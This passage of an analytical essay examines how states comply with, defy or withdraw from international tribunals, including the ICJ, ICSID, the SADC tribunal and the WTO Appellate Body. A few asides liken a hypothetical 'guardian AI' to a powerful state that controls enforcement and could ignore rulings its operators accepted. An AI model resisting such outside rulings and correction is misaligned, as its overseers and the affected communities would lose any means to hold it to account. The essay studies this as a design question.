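The United States did neither, and Congress approved another $100 million for the Contras that year. Nicaragua went to the Security Council, where eleven of the fifteen members voted on 31 July 1986, and again on 28 October, for a resolution calling for full compliance. Three members abstained and the United States vetoed the resolution both times. In November the General Assembly passed a similar resolution by 94 votes to 3, but the Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters. Nicaragua also asked the court to fix the compensation. Before the judges could do so, Nicaraguan voters replaced the Sandinistas with Violeta Chamorro, who wanted good relations with Washington and needed its aid. Her government dropped the case in September 1991, and the United States never paid.

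This is the clearest example of a respondent that controls enforcement, as a guardian AI would. I suspect abolishing the veto would have changed little.

Even if the resolution had passed with its eleven votes, another country would have had to make the United States obey it, and none was in a position to do so.

### A president who could not deliver

In the Nicaragua case the American government itself refused to comply. In *Avena and Other Mexican Nationals*, the president tried to comply and failed.

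Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, police who arrest a foreigner must tell him that he can contact his consulate. American police had failed to do so with dozens of Mexicans who were later sentenced to death. In 2004 the court ruled that the United States had to review and reconsider the convictions and sentences of 51 of them, but let it choose how. Webb recounts in *Patience and Perseverance* that President George W. Bush declared in 2005 that state courts would give effect to the ruling. Texas, which held a prisoner named José Medellín, refused.

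The US Supreme Court sided with Texas in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The majority read "undertakes to comply" in Article 94 as a promise that governments would act in future, not as an instruction to American courts. Congress could have turned the ICJ's ruling into domestic law but had not, and the president could not do it alone. The majority also noted that the Charter's remedy for defiance was an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto, and treated this as a reason to give the judgment less force at home. In July 2008 the ICJ ordered the United States to prevent Medellín's execution while it considered a further request from Mexico. Texas executed him in August, and the ICJ found in January 2009 that the United States had breached the order.

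The ICJ ruled in 2012 that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity by hearing claims over Nazi war crimes. Italy's parliament passed a law to stop such suits, but in 2014 the Italian Constitutional Court held that the ICJ's ruling was incompatible with the victims' right to go to court. Germany sued Italy again in April 2022. The next day Italy created a compensation fund for the victims, and Germany soon withdrew its request for urgent orders.

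Webb concludes that governments tend to respond to a judgment faster than domestic courts do, and that in a democracy those courts can undo the government's response years later. A company running a guardian AI might be in Bush's position if it accepted a ruling but could not make the AI follow it.

### States that gave up territory

States sometimes obey the court even when they have to give up something they fought for. Libya had kept troops in the Aouzou Strip, a band of desert on its border with Chad, since the 1970s, and the two countries had fought a war over it. In February 1994 the court awarded the whole strip to Chad. Libya at first rejected the ruling and reportedly sent reinforcements. But the two governments then negotiated a withdrawal, and the last Libyan troops had reportedly left by the end of May.

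The Security Council helped by sending observers to watch the Libyan troops leave. Libya had lost the case but agreed to withdraw, so the Council did not have to coerce it. Libya was also under UN sanctions over the Lockerbie bombing, and this may have given it another reason to look cooperative. Later reports described Libyan nationals and Libyan-backed rebels in the strip. Colter Paulson, a lawyer who studied the court's record, suggested that Libya might have felt more pressure to stay out if other countries had praised it for leaving.

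In 2002 the court awarded the Bakassi Peninsula to Cameroon, a much smaller country than Nigeria, and told Nigeria to withdraw its soldiers, police and administrators "expeditiously and without condition". Nigeria refused at first. The UN Secretary-General's office mediated, and a joint commission worked through the details, including what would happen to the people living on the peninsula. In June 2006 the two presidents signed an agreement on the withdrawal, and Nigeria pulled out its forces.

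Four years is slow, but Nigeria gave up land it could have held by force, and it is hard to see why it would have done so without the ruling. In both cases outsiders gave the loser time and a dignified way to leave. Neither Libya nor Nigeria had a veto on the Security Council, but the Council never tried to force them out, so the lack of a veto can't fully explain why they left.

### The orders against Russia and Israel

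A case can take years, so the court can issue provisional measures, which are orders to protect the parties' rights until it decides. For decades states disputed whether these orders were binding. In 1999 Arizona executed Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, even though the court had ordered the United States to do everything it could to prevent the execution. The court settled the question in 2001, when it ruled in his case that provisional measures are binding.

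States still ignore many of the court's orders. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations and to ensure that forces it supported or controlled took no steps to further them. It also told both countries not to aggravate the dispute. A Kremlin spokesman replied that Russia could not take the decision into account because the parties had not both consented. Russia was still fighting when Garay and colleagues wrote in autumn 2025.

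Ukraine brought the case under the Genocide Convention, arguing that Russia had used false claims of genocide as a pretext for war. In February 2024 the judges found that they lacked jurisdiction over two of Ukraine's core claims, as *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* notes. Völkerrechtsblog's *When does the obligation to comply with provisional measures end* argues that the order to suspend operations therefore probably lapsed, while the order not to aggravate the dispute probably still stands. If so, Russia defied the main order for almost two years and then was no longer bound by it, even though it hadn't changed its conduct.

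The International Court of Justice issued Israel three sets of orders between January and May 2024, in a case South Africa brought over the war in Gaza. The judges first told Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts, then to take "immediate and effective" steps to carry out the earlier order, and finally to halt its offensive in Rafah. Garay and colleagues conclude that Israel has not complied with any of the three. The Human Rights Watch report they cite dates from February 2024, so it can support that conclusion only for the first order. Israel denies committing genocide. It continued the Rafah offensive, and Israeli officials read the order as forbidding only operations that would threaten the Palestinians' survival as a group.

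Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) puts compliance with provisional measures at around half of cases since 2001. But whenever the judges have ordered a state to report on its compliance, it has filed the report. In 2020, for example, the court ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and to report regularly. Myanmar filed twelve reports, which the court published in January 2026 along with The Gambia's comments, almost 1,600 pages in all. Meanwhile, according to Garay and colleagues, attacks on the Rohingya continued, some resembling the atrocities that had led to the case.

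A rule in force since February 2026 requires the court to publish such reports as soon as possible unless a party objects and the judges agree to keep them private. This should help outsiders compare a government's account with the facts, but only where a report exists, and the judges never asked Russia for one. Gapsa (2022) wondered whether the judges had expected Russia to disobey anyway.

Garay and colleagues propose that other states enforce the court's judgments. They accept that a judgment binds only the parties, but argue that the losing state owes compliance to every state, because the court is one of the main alternatives to war. Any state could then press the offender to comply by taking countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation towards the offender. UN members could also refuse to elect the offender's candidates to the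 court, or suspend or expel the offender from the UN.

The proposal would help most against a moderately powerful state. The Security Council must recommend any suspension or expulsion from the UN, so a permanent member could veto action against itself. Countermeasures can't be vetoed, but Russia has been under heavy sanctions since 2022 and has kept fighting.

### Compliance and effectiveness

Llamzon, using a test he takes from Paulson, says a state complies only if it accepts the judgment as final and carries out its obligations reasonably and in good faith. He separates ordinary non-compliance, which comes in degrees, from defiance, where a state rejects a judgment as invalid and refuses to obey it. El Salvador's slow work on the border was at worst partial non-compliance, whereas the American response to the Nicaragua judgment was defiance. Angry speeches do not count as defiance if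 the state later does what the judges asked.

A high compliance rate doesn't prove that the ICJ is effective. Yuval Shany, a law professor, judges a court's effectiveness by how far it achieves the goals its founders set for it, which for the ICJ include settling disputes peacefully. Robert Howse, who defended the WTO's panels, and Ruti Teitel argue in *Beyond Compliance* (2010) that counting obeyed rulings misses much of what international law does, such as changing how governments bargain and which arguments they can make.

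Greece's conduct eventually matched a ruling against it, but a bargain over its northern neighbour's name probably explains the change better than the ruling does. In 2011 the court found that Greece had broken an agreement with the neighbour by objecting to that country's entry into NATO. Webb counts Greece as having complied in February 2019, when it ratified the country's NATO membership. By then the neighbour had agreed to change its name to North Macedonia, which Greece had wanted all along.

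Llamzon himself blurs the distinction between complying with a judgment and resolving the dispute. He writes that if a judgment reduces tensions and resolves the source of a dispute, compliance "will have been achieved". By that test, a state could ignore most of an order and still count as compliant if the dispute died down. The Nicaragua case ended with friendlier relations between the two governments, which is not the same as compliance.

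### What the studies counted

Most researchers who have studied the court's final judgments report a good record of compliance. In a 2004 book, Constanze Schulte examined the 27 cases that had reached a judgment on the merits by the end of 2003 and called compliance generally satisfactory. She found open and wilful disregard in only four cases, of which Nicaragua was the last. Some of those four still ended in partial or late compliance. For example, in 1949 the court decided a British claim against Albania over damaged warships, and the two countries carried out a settlement in 1996.

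The same year, Paulson was slightly less optimistic in *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*. He found no direct defiance after Nicaragua, but he identified five judgments with compliance problems, including Libya/Chad and Cameroon v. Nigeria. By his figures, full compliance fell from 80% of decisions between 1946 and 1987 to 60% between 1987 and 2004. Llamzon reexamined the five judgments and concluded that almost all the court's decisions had achieved substantial, if imperfect, compliance. Jones, in *Why Comply*, considered only judgments on the merits since Nicaragua and also found no state that had deliberately and permanently refused to obey. Texas had already executed Medellín by then, so this conclusion depends on a narrow definition of defiance.

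States comply especially often with rulings on territorial disputes. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* counts 29 such decisions by the ICJ and its predecessor. States carried out 25 of them (86%), carried out three more after an appeal, and failed to carry out one.

Webb's newer count shows much lower compliance. Of 20 final judgments over roughly a decade, she classes five as fully obeyed, four as partly obeyed, four as not obeyed, and five as imposing no obligation. She does not explain the other two. Of the 13 classified judgments that did impose obligations, states fully obeyed five (38%) and at least partly obeyed nine (69%).

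States have had less time to comply with recent judgments, so the figures of 80%, 60% and 38% don't establish that compliance has collapsed. Nigeria took four years to leave Bakassi, and a researcher who checked after two would have recorded defiance. Webb counts a March 2023 judgment ordering the United States to compensate Iran among her four failures because nobody had reported any negotiations by October, barely half a year later. Some of her other entries are clearer. Kenya rejected a 2021 ruling on its sea border with Somalia outright, and Japan responded to a 2014 ruling against its Antarctic whaling programme by starting a new one.

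The researchers also had to make difficult judgments about what counts as compliance. In 2022 the court told Colombia to stop interfering with Nicaraguan ships in Nicaraguan waters. Colombian officials replied that nobody had ordered their navy to leave. Webb calls this partial compliance and blames vague wording in the judgment, but another researcher could reasonably have classified it differently.

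### Why the rate can mislead

A more basic difficulty is that the court hears only the cases that states let it hear. *Facing a Blow to Sovereignty* (2018) reports Shany's warning that states may bring mainly disputes that are easy to resolve, which would make a simple compliance rate a poor measure of the court's power.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose states have 100 disputes. Sixty are easy, and the loser obeys the ruling 95% of the time. Forty are hard because they involve wars or vital interests, and the loser obeys only 40% of the time. Now suppose states keep 30 of the hard disputes out of court by refusing consent.

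| Cases heard | Easy cases obeyed | Hard cases obeyed | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 disputes | 57 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 73 of 100, or 73% |
| 30 hard disputes kept out | 57 of 60 | 4 of 10 | 61 of 70, or 87% |

The rate rises by 14 percentage points although no state behaves any better. Thirty serious disputes have simply gone without a judge.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in 1996. They observed that states keep most of their treaty promises, but this may be because states mostly promise what they would have done anyway. Whether a treaty matters depends on how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done. By that standard, Nigeria's withdrawal from Bakassi is better evidence of the court's influence than several small debts paid on time.

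Selection can also make a court look worse. If more hard disputes reach the judges, the compliance rate falls even if states are as obedient as before. At the invented compliance rates of 95% for easy cases and 40% for hard ones, an overall rate of 80% means that about 27% of cases are hard, and a rate of 60% means that about 64% are. A change in the mix of cases could therefore account for the whole decline that Paulson found, but only if the share of hard cases more than doubled. The same effect probably explains part of the recent trouble with provisional measures, since the court now receives more requests to intervene in wars.

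Some evidence suggests that requiring consent filters out the hard cases. Shigeru Oda, a former judge on the court, reviewed 47 cases that it had disposed of by the end of 1999. In 19, the respondent had agreed to the case or raised no objection. In the other 28, it had contested the court's jurisdiction. The judges dismissed 13 of those 28 for lack of jurisdiction and the applicants withdrew two more, so more than half never got a ruling on the merits. Oda's count can't include disputes that nobody filed because the respondent had never consented to the court's jurisdiction.

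Llamzon found that the way a case reached the court was a poor predictor of whether states complied with the judgment. This suggests that willingness to be judged does not explain compliance. If it did, states should comply more readily when both sides have agreed to send a particular dispute to the court than when one side brings the case against the other's wishes. El Salvador and Honduras jointly asked the court to draw their border, and they were still quarrelling over it a decade later.

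This is good evidence against the claim that a reluctant respondent will always disobey. It is weaker evidence about disputes the court never heard because a state didn't consent, since Llamzon could compare only cases that reached a judgment. He also suspected that the compliance record improved after Nicaragua partly because the judges had become more cautious about claiming jurisdiction, which would also affect which cases reached a judgment. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom still accepts the court's general jurisdiction, with significant reservations. The others can still face cases under particular treaties, as Russia did in 2022. But the record contains few judgments against the states best able to ignore one, and a guardian AI would be more like those states than like El Salvador.

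## How states withdraw from investor-state arbitration

A state that has consented to a tribunal's jurisdiction may later want to withdraw that consent. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, and since 2007 several governments, including those of Bolivia and Germany, have left treaties that let foreign investors sue them.

A government can leave a treaty, remain a member but refuse to pay an award, or agree with the other members to close the tribunal for everyone. Leaving has probably done tribunals the least damage of the three, mainly because the treaties make it slow.

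### What a state has to leave

ICSID's *Contracting States and Measures Taken by Them* (2026) sets out Article 25(1) of the ICSID Convention, which limits ICSID to legal disputes that arise directly out of an investment and are between a member state and a national of another member. A state consents to arbitration separately from joining the convention, usually in an investment treaty, so it can leave the convention while its investment treaties stay in force, or end those treaties and remain in the convention, as Indonesia has.

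Short of withdrawing, a member can use Article 25(4) to announce which classes of dispute it would or would not consider submitting. Seven states have such notices on file. China would consider submitting only disputes over compensation for expropriation and nationalisation, and Saudi Arabia reserves the right to exclude oil disputes.

A notice to ICSID that a state will not arbitrate certain disputes may not block claims under its existing investment treaties. In December 2007 Ecuador notified ICSID that it would not arbitrate disputes over oil, gas and minerals there, and said it was withdrawing any earlier offer to do so that an investor had not yet accepted. Murphy, an American oil company, filed a claim anyway. The arbitrators held in 2010 that Ecuador could not use such a notice to change its investment treaty with the United States. They dismissed the case only because Murphy had skipped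 a waiting period, and Murphy later won under a different set of arbitration rules.

A state begins full withdrawal with a denunciation, its formal notice that it is leaving a treaty. The drafters of the ICSID Convention debated whether to require a waiting period, according to *The ICSID Convention*, a standard commentary. They settled on six months, in Article 71. Under Article 72, consent given before the notice stays binding. In *Article 72*, Schreuer, Malintoppi and colleagues (2010) trace this rule through every draft of the convention.

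Article 72 clearly protects a case that is already under way, but it is much less clear whether it protects an investor who has not yet filed. Suppose a state's treaty offers arbitration to investors, the state denounces the convention in January, and a company files a claim in June. If the treaty's standing offer counts as consent, the state consented years ago and the claim can go ahead. If consent exists only once an investor accepts the offer, the company is too late, because no investor had accepted it when the notice of denunciation arrived.

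Tribunals have disagreed about whether investors can still file a case after a state gives notice of withdrawal but before the withdrawal takes effect, so the answer can depend on who the arbitrators are. Two bottle-making companies owned by the American firm Owens-Illinois sued Venezuela in July 2012, a few days before its withdrawal took effect. As Aceris Law recounts, the tribunal refused to hear them because they had filed after Venezuela gave notice. A company called Blue Bank filed during the same six-month notice period, and its tribunal held that investors could still accept Venezuela's offer to arbitrate until the withdrawal took effect, though Blue Bank lost on other grounds.

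Investment treaties usually contain a survival clause, which keeps protections in force for a period after a state leaves, commonly ten to twenty years. The clause covers only investments made while the treaty was in force. If a state ends a treaty with a ten-year clause in 2015, the owner of a mine built in 2010 can still bring a claim in 2024, but the owner of a mine built in 2016 has no protection under that treaty.

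### Four states left ICSID, and two came back

| State | World Bank received notice | Exit took effect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 2 May 2007 | 3 November 2007 | Outside; a bill allowing international arbitration is pending |
| Ecuador | 6 July 2009 | 7 January 2010 | Member again since 3 September 2021 |
| Venezuela | 24 January 2012 | 25 July 2012 | Outside, on ICSID's July 2026 list |
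| Honduras | 24 February 2024 | 25 August 2024 | Member again since 16 August 2026 |

**Bolivia** left under Evo Morales, the year after he began nationalising the gas industry. *La nueva Ley de Inversiones necesita al CIASI* (2026), a Hoy Bolivia column urging the country to rejoin, recalls his government's argument that Bolivia should settle its disputes with foreign companies at home. President Rodrigo Paz has since moved some way towards rejoining. In August 2026 he sent the legislature a bill that would open the way to international arbitration and require a law for any future nationalisation (eju.tv, *Gobierno envía ley de Inversiones*, 2026). On 23 November he was still asking legislators to pass it by the end of the year (Red Uno, *Paz pide a la Asamblea aprobar la Ley de Inversiones*, 2026).

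**Ecuador** left ICSID under Rafael Correa, during expensive disputes with oil companies. Its 2008 constitution forbids treaties that hand certain disputes with private parties to international arbitrators, and in 2017 it ended its remaining bilateral investment treaties. Guillermo Lasso took Ecuador back into ICSID soon after becoming president in 2021, but in April 2024 voters rejected a proposal to lift the constitutional restriction, by roughly two to one. Ecuador is therefore a member again, but its constitution makes it difficult to give new consent to arbitration.

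**Venezuela** gave notice that it was leaving ICSID while ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips were pursuing claims against it over nationalised oil projects. In 2025 it became one of the first three members of the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed), along with China and Nicaragua, according to IOMed's *The Convention on the Establishment of the International Organization for Mediation* (2025). A mediator can only propose a settlement, which Venezuela is free to reject. American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and in April the World Bank resumed dealings with the interim government, according to Expreso's *El FMI y el Banco Mundial reanudan vínculos con Venezuela* (2026). By July, Venezuela had still not rejoined ICSID.

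Honduras left ICSID mainly because of one claim. In 2022 its left-wing government under Xiomara Castro repealed the law behind special zones with their own regulations, and the company behind one of these zones, Honduras Próspera, sued. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) puts the claim at $10.8 billion, close to a third of the country's annual output. The government said leaving would protect sovereignty and public money. Its conservative successor took office in January 2026 and signed the ICSID convention again in March, over the objections of Indigenous and human rights groups. When Honduras ratified the convention in July, ICSID (2026) counted it as the 159th member, the same total it had listed two years earlier, just before Honduras left.

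In both countries that returned, a new government reversed an earlier government's policy. This suggests that withdrawals reflect domestic politics at least as much as a settled national judgment about the tribunal.

### Ending the investment treaties

India and South Africa never joined ICSID, so they had to end the treaties that contained their consent to arbitration. South Africa began in 2012, after Italian mining investors challenged its law on black economic empowerment, a policy meant to repair some of the damage of apartheid. It ended a series of treaties with European countries and replaced them with a domestic law under which foreign investors mainly rely on South African courts.

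India lost its first investment treaty case in 2011, to an Australian company that had waited about nine years for Indian courts to enforce a commercial award. India then published a stricter model treaty and in 2016 sent dozens of countries notices terminating their existing treaties. The new model still allows arbitration, but normally only after an investor has spent five years seeking a remedy in India.

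Indonesia announced in 2014 that it would let its investment treaty with the Netherlands lapse and review its others. At the time, it faced a claim of more than $1 billion from the British company Churchill Mining, which later lost because its case rested on forged documents. Indonesia ended more than twenty treaties, then signed new ones with Singapore and Switzerland on terms it preferred. All three countries tried to reduce their exposure to claims, but only South Africa came close to abandoning investor-state arbitration.

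The largest recent withdrawal has been from the 1994 Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments across Europe and parts of Asia. Governments that wanted to close coal plants or stop drilling worried that owners would sue. Italy left at the start of 2016. France, Germany and Poland followed in December 2023, and the United Kingdom, the European Union and several more of its member states had left by mid-2025.

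Withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty takes effect a year after notice, and a survival clause then protects existing investments for another 20 years. Germany's exit took effect in December 2023, so investors can rely on the treaty until December 2043 for investments made before the exit. That period spans five German parliaments if each lasts its full four years. A government that withdraws bears the political consequences immediately, while most of the benefit goes to later governments.

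In 2017, more than a year after Italy had left the treaty, the British oil company Rockhopper sued the country for refusing it a drilling concession. Rockhopper won about €190 million in 2022, but a review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators.

In 2020, 23 European Union members agreed to end more than a hundred investment treaties among themselves and to cancel the treaties' survival clauses. A survival clause stops a government from escaping its obligations by withdrawing alone, but it protects investors much less when all the governments in a treaty agree to cancel it. Lawyers still argue over whether governments can take these protections from investors who have already relied on them.

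### Did leaving reduce claims or investment?

Leaving ICSID did not stop claims in the short run, and the six months' notice may have led some investors to file sooner. Investors filed three new claims against Honduras before its exit took effect, two from renewable energy companies and one over property development, according to La Prensa's *Honduras fortalece seguridad jurídica con regreso al Ciadi, tras 18 meses fuera* (2026). Honduras also had eight bilateral treaties and nine trade agreements in force at the time that offered ICSID arbitration, according to Mondaq's *Honduras Denounces the ICSID Convention*.

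After a state leaves the ICSID convention, investors can also bring claims under other arbitration rules. BBVA, a Spanish bank, sued Bolivia in 2018 over the nationalisation of its pension business, eleven years after Bolivia had left. It used ICSID's Additional Facility, a separate set of rules for disputes in which one side is outside the convention. New claimants against Venezuela have turned to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, according to Diario Financiero's *¿Cuántos casos ha enfrentado Venezuela en materia de arbitrajes de inversiones*. By early 2026 Venezuela had faced 66 known investment cases, more than any other state, of which 57 had gone through ICSID and 12 were still pending.

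These figures don't prove that leaving was useless. Most of the claims grew out of measures that governments took before they left, and nobody knows how many Venezuela would have faced if it had stayed. Ending investment treaties should eventually reduce claims because new investments are no longer covered, but most of the politicians who choose to end them will probably have left office by then.

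The evidence on whether ending treaties reduces investment is mixed. Public Citizen, an American campaign group critical of investor arbitration, compared investment before and after several countries ended treaties, and reported in 2018 that it had found no harm. Such a comparison can't separate the effect of ending a treaty from that of other factors, such as changes in the price of oil.

Simon Hartmann and Rok Spruk used a better design in *The impact of unilateral BIT terminations on FDI* (2023). They built a "synthetic India", a weighted mix of other countries whose investment had tracked India's before 2016, to estimate how much investment India would have received if it had kept its treaties. Actual investment fell below the estimate after the terminations. But that gap also includes the effects of anything else peculiar to India in those years. India abruptly cancelled most of its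 banknotes in November 2016 and overhauled its sales taxes in 2017, so I would trust the direction of the result more than its size.

The treaties may also have attracted little investment. Josef Brada, Zdenek Drabek and Ichiro Iwasaki pooled 2,107 estimates from 74 studies in a 2021 meta-analysis and concluded that the average effect of investment treaties was small enough to treat as zero. If so, ending them should not do much harm. The effect could still be larger in a country that ends dozens at once, since investors may read that as a sign of how the government will treat them.

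States also tend to leave after investors have sued them, and the lawsuits may themselves deter investment. Todd Allee and Clint Peinhardt found in *Contingent Credibility* (2011) that treaties increased investment only for governments that faced no later claims at ICSID. Governments that faced claims lost investment, and lost more if they were defeated. A fall in investment after a state leaves could therefore be a delayed reaction to the dispute that caused it to leave.

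ICSID says membership helps states attract investment, but it has an obvious interest in saying so. Graco Pérez, a Honduran lawyer who supported his country's return, told La Prensa that rejoining was one step among many, along with clear laws and public safety, which seems about right.

### Leaving and refusing to pay

Articles 53 to 55 of the ICSID Convention make an award binding on both sides and require every member state's courts to enforce any payment it orders, but state immunity still protects much government property, such as embassies, from seizure.

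A state gains little under these articles by leaving. All the other members must still enforce ICSID awards against a former member, so an investor who holds one can go to their courts. Ecuador had been out of ICSID for almost six years when, in late 2015, a review committee left it owing about $1 billion to the American company Occidental. It agreed to pay the following year. Bolivia says it will pay BBVA the $105 million it owes, according to Swissinfo's *El Gobierno boliviano anuncia que pagará indemnización de 105 millones de dólares*.

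The BBVA case shows that a state outside the ICSID Convention can challenge an award in national courts, which can review awards made under the Additional Facility but not those made under the Convention. Bolivia asked the Dutch courts to annul the award and finally lost in the Dutch Supreme Court, but the challenge gave it nearly four years of delay. That was perhaps the most it could hope for, since Bolivia has won only two of 28 international arbitrations, according to Infobae's *Un fallo internacional obliga a Bolivia a indemnizar a un reconocido banco* (2026).

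Spain, by contrast, has stayed in ICSID but resisted paying most of more than twenty awards to investors who lost money when it cut its renewable energy subsidies. It is under legal pressure not to pay, because the European Commission says that paying would itself be illegal state aid under EU law. Investors have pursued Spanish assets as far as Australia, where the High Court ruled in 2023 that Spain, by joining the ICSID Convention, had given up its immunity from having the awards recognised and turned into court judgments. Spain kept its immunity from seizure of its property, however, so the investors still had to find assets they could lawfully take.

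Investors sometimes get paid by finding a state's assets abroad. India lost a $1.2 billion tax case to Cairn, a British oil company, in December 2020 and did not pay. The following summer, a French court let Cairn freeze flats in Paris owned by the Indian government. Within weeks India repealed the tax law at issue, and it later refunded about $1 billion. Cairn could seek the freeze in France even though India had never joined ICSID, because the New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in most countries to enforce foreign arbitral awards.

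Refusal to pay is a more serious threat to a tribunal than withdrawal. A state that leaves has usually accepted that the tribunal could judge it while it was a member. A state that stays but refuses to pay weakens every award, including those against other states, because investors have less reason to bring a case if they expect to spend ten years looking for state assets to seize.

### The tribunal that its members closed

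The Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional organisation, used to have a tribunal in Windhoek, Namibia, where individuals could sue their own governments. In 2007 Mike Campbell, a white Zimbabwean farmer, asked it to stop Zimbabwe from taking his land without compensation. Zimbabwe had amended its constitution so that its courts could not hear such challenges. More than seventy other farmers joined the case.

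In November 2008 the tribunal ruled for the farmers. It found that Zimbabwe had denied them access to a court and discriminated against them on the basis of race, and that it owed them compensation. Zimbabwe refused to comply. The tribunal could only report this to the Summit, the meeting of SADC's heads of state and government, and it did so more than once.

The Summit responded in August 2010 by stopping the tribunal from taking new cases while consultants reviewed its role. The consultants reported that the tribunal had been lawfully set up and that its decisions were binding. In May 2011 the leaders nevertheless extended the suspension and declined to reappoint or replace judges whose terms were ending. In 2012 they decided that any future tribunal would hear only disputes between states. They signed a protocol to make this change in 2014, but ten years later too few members had ratified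 it for it to take effect.

A state that leaves a tribunal removes only itself, and investors can still sue the remaining members. Zimbabwe stayed in SADC and, because it disliked a judgment, persuaded the other governments to shut the tribunal to everyone, including people with complaints against governments that had always behaved well. No notice period or survival clause protected the farmers. The other leaders may have agreed because they saw that their own citizens could sue them next.

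South Africa's highest court allowed the farmers to enforce a costs order from the tribunal against Zimbabwe's property, and a Zimbabwean government house in Cape Town was auctioned in 2015. In 2018 the same court ruled that South Africa's president had acted unlawfully by helping to suspend the tribunal and signing the 2014 protocol, but neither ruling restored the tribunal.

The governments that created a dispute body over a guardian AI could close it in the same way if they had the power to abolish it by agreement. The community with the sealed laboratory would have a complaint that was inconvenient to the AI's operators and frightening to its neighbours, and it would have no say in the decision to close the body unless the charter gave it one.

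### Does a right to leave destroy a tribunal?

The argument against letting states leave is that a tribunal matters most when a powerful party expects to lose, and that party has the strongest reason to leave. Each departure also makes the next one easier for a government to defend at home. Judges may soften their rulings to keep a dissatisfied member from leaving, so the threat of withdrawal can do damage even if no state withdraws.

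ICSID does not appear to be collapsing. Four states have left in its sixty years, and two have returned. New cases fell slightly, from 67 in the year to June 2025 to 60 the following year, but HSF Kramer reports that the number of cases under administration reached a record. The small number of exits does not prove that members are content, because a government that understands Article 72 and the survival clauses in its own treaties may conclude that leaving would not help with the claims it is worried about.

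One reply draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines what people do when a firm or organisation they depend on gets worse. They can exit, by buying elsewhere or resigning, or use voice, by complaining and pressing for change. Managers learn from exits that something is wrong, and the possibility of exit gives them a reason to listen to complaints. This suggests that departures from tribunals can also serve as a warning.

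In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer argues that a right to leave makes states more willing to sign a treaty or accept stricter obligations, because it insures them against results they can't foresee. He found more than 1,500 denunciations and withdrawals from multilateral treaties since 1945, so leaving is fairly ordinary. If ICSID had been impossible to leave, some of its 159 members would probably have stayed out, though nobody can say how many.

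However, Hirschman's book also suggests that departures may not push an institution to improve. He had been puzzled that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though customers could switch to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, so the railway lost its most determined critics, and it could do without their fares because the state covered its losses. ICSID is in a somewhat similar position. Its members pay no fees, so it loses no dues when a state leaves, and the departing state gives up its vote on the council that adopts ICSID's rules.

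Discontented states have kept a say in reform partly because the main talks take place outside ICSID. In 2017 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) asked its Working Group III to consider reforming investor-state arbitration. UN members can take part whether or not they belong to ICSID. South Africa and Ecuador both submitted proposals in 2019, when South Africa was still ending treaties and Ecuador was outside ICSID. The exits were one reason for the talks, along with the European Union's plans for a court and many governments' complaints about cost, inconsistent rulings and biased arbitrators. The exits also made it harder to claim that only a few states that had lost cases were unhappy.

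The talks at UNCITRAL have produced results mostly where agreement was easiest. In 2023 the commission adopted a code of conduct for arbitrators and texts on mediation, and in 2024 it approved in principle the statute of a centre to advise poorer states on their cases. The more ambitious proposals are for an appeals tribunal and a permanent court with full-time judges, which the European Union has promoted. States could choose whether to join either body, so a country that preferred the present system could not stop the others from going ahead.

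A permanent court would take the choice of judges away from the two sides in each case and give it to governments collectively. Investors can object that only potential respondents would choose the judges. The court would also need a way to fill its seats when governments disagree, similar to the ICSID chairman's power to appoint missing arbitrators.

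## Did the tribunals overstep, or did powerful states refuse to be bound?

Governments that block a tribunal's judges or leave its treaty usually say that the tribunal went beyond what they had agreed to. Their critics answer that these governments just dislike losing. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If judges overstepped, the founders of a dispute body should limit its powers more tightly. But if powerful parties won't accept any ruling that requires them to give up much, tighter limits will achieve little and could leave the body too weak to help anyone.

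### The American case against the Appellate Body

The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates and litigates over trade for the American government, argued at length in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) that the Appellate Body had overreached. The WTO's dispute settlement treaty promises that rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" of members. In USTR's view, the Appellate Body broke that promise for years, leaving Americans subject to rules made by three people in Geneva without the agreement of their government or Congress.

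The longest quarrel was over zeroing, a way of calculating dumping. Dumping means exporting a product for less than it sells for at home, and the importing government may charge an extra duty to cover the gap. Suppose steel sells for $100 a tonne in its home market, and the steelmaker exports one tonne to the United States at $80 and another at $120. If officials count both sales, the dumping margin is

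((100 − 80) + (100 − 120)) / (80 + 120) = 0%.

American officials treated any negative difference as zero, which gives

((100 − 80) + 0) / (80 + 120) = 10%.

From 2001 the Appellate Body held in a series of cases that officials must count all the sales. USTR replied that nothing in the WTO's Antidumping Agreement prohibits zeroing, and that the judges kept changing their reasons for saying it did. The agreement also tells panels to accept a national authority's reading if the text permits more than one. The Appellate Body kept finding that the text permitted only one, although several panels had accepted zeroing under the same text. This is probably the Americans' best legal point. But the first ruling against zeroing came in a case India brought against the European Union, so the judges did not invent the rule to catch the United States.

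The complaint about deadlines is simpler. Under the treaty, an appeal may "in no case" take more than 90 days. According to USTR, the Appellate Body generally met this limit until 2011, then missed it routinely without consulting the parties, and some appeals took over a year. WTO remedies apply only to the future, so each month of delay benefits a government that is breaking the rules. USTR also argued that judges in a hurry are less likely to write about questions they don't need to answer.

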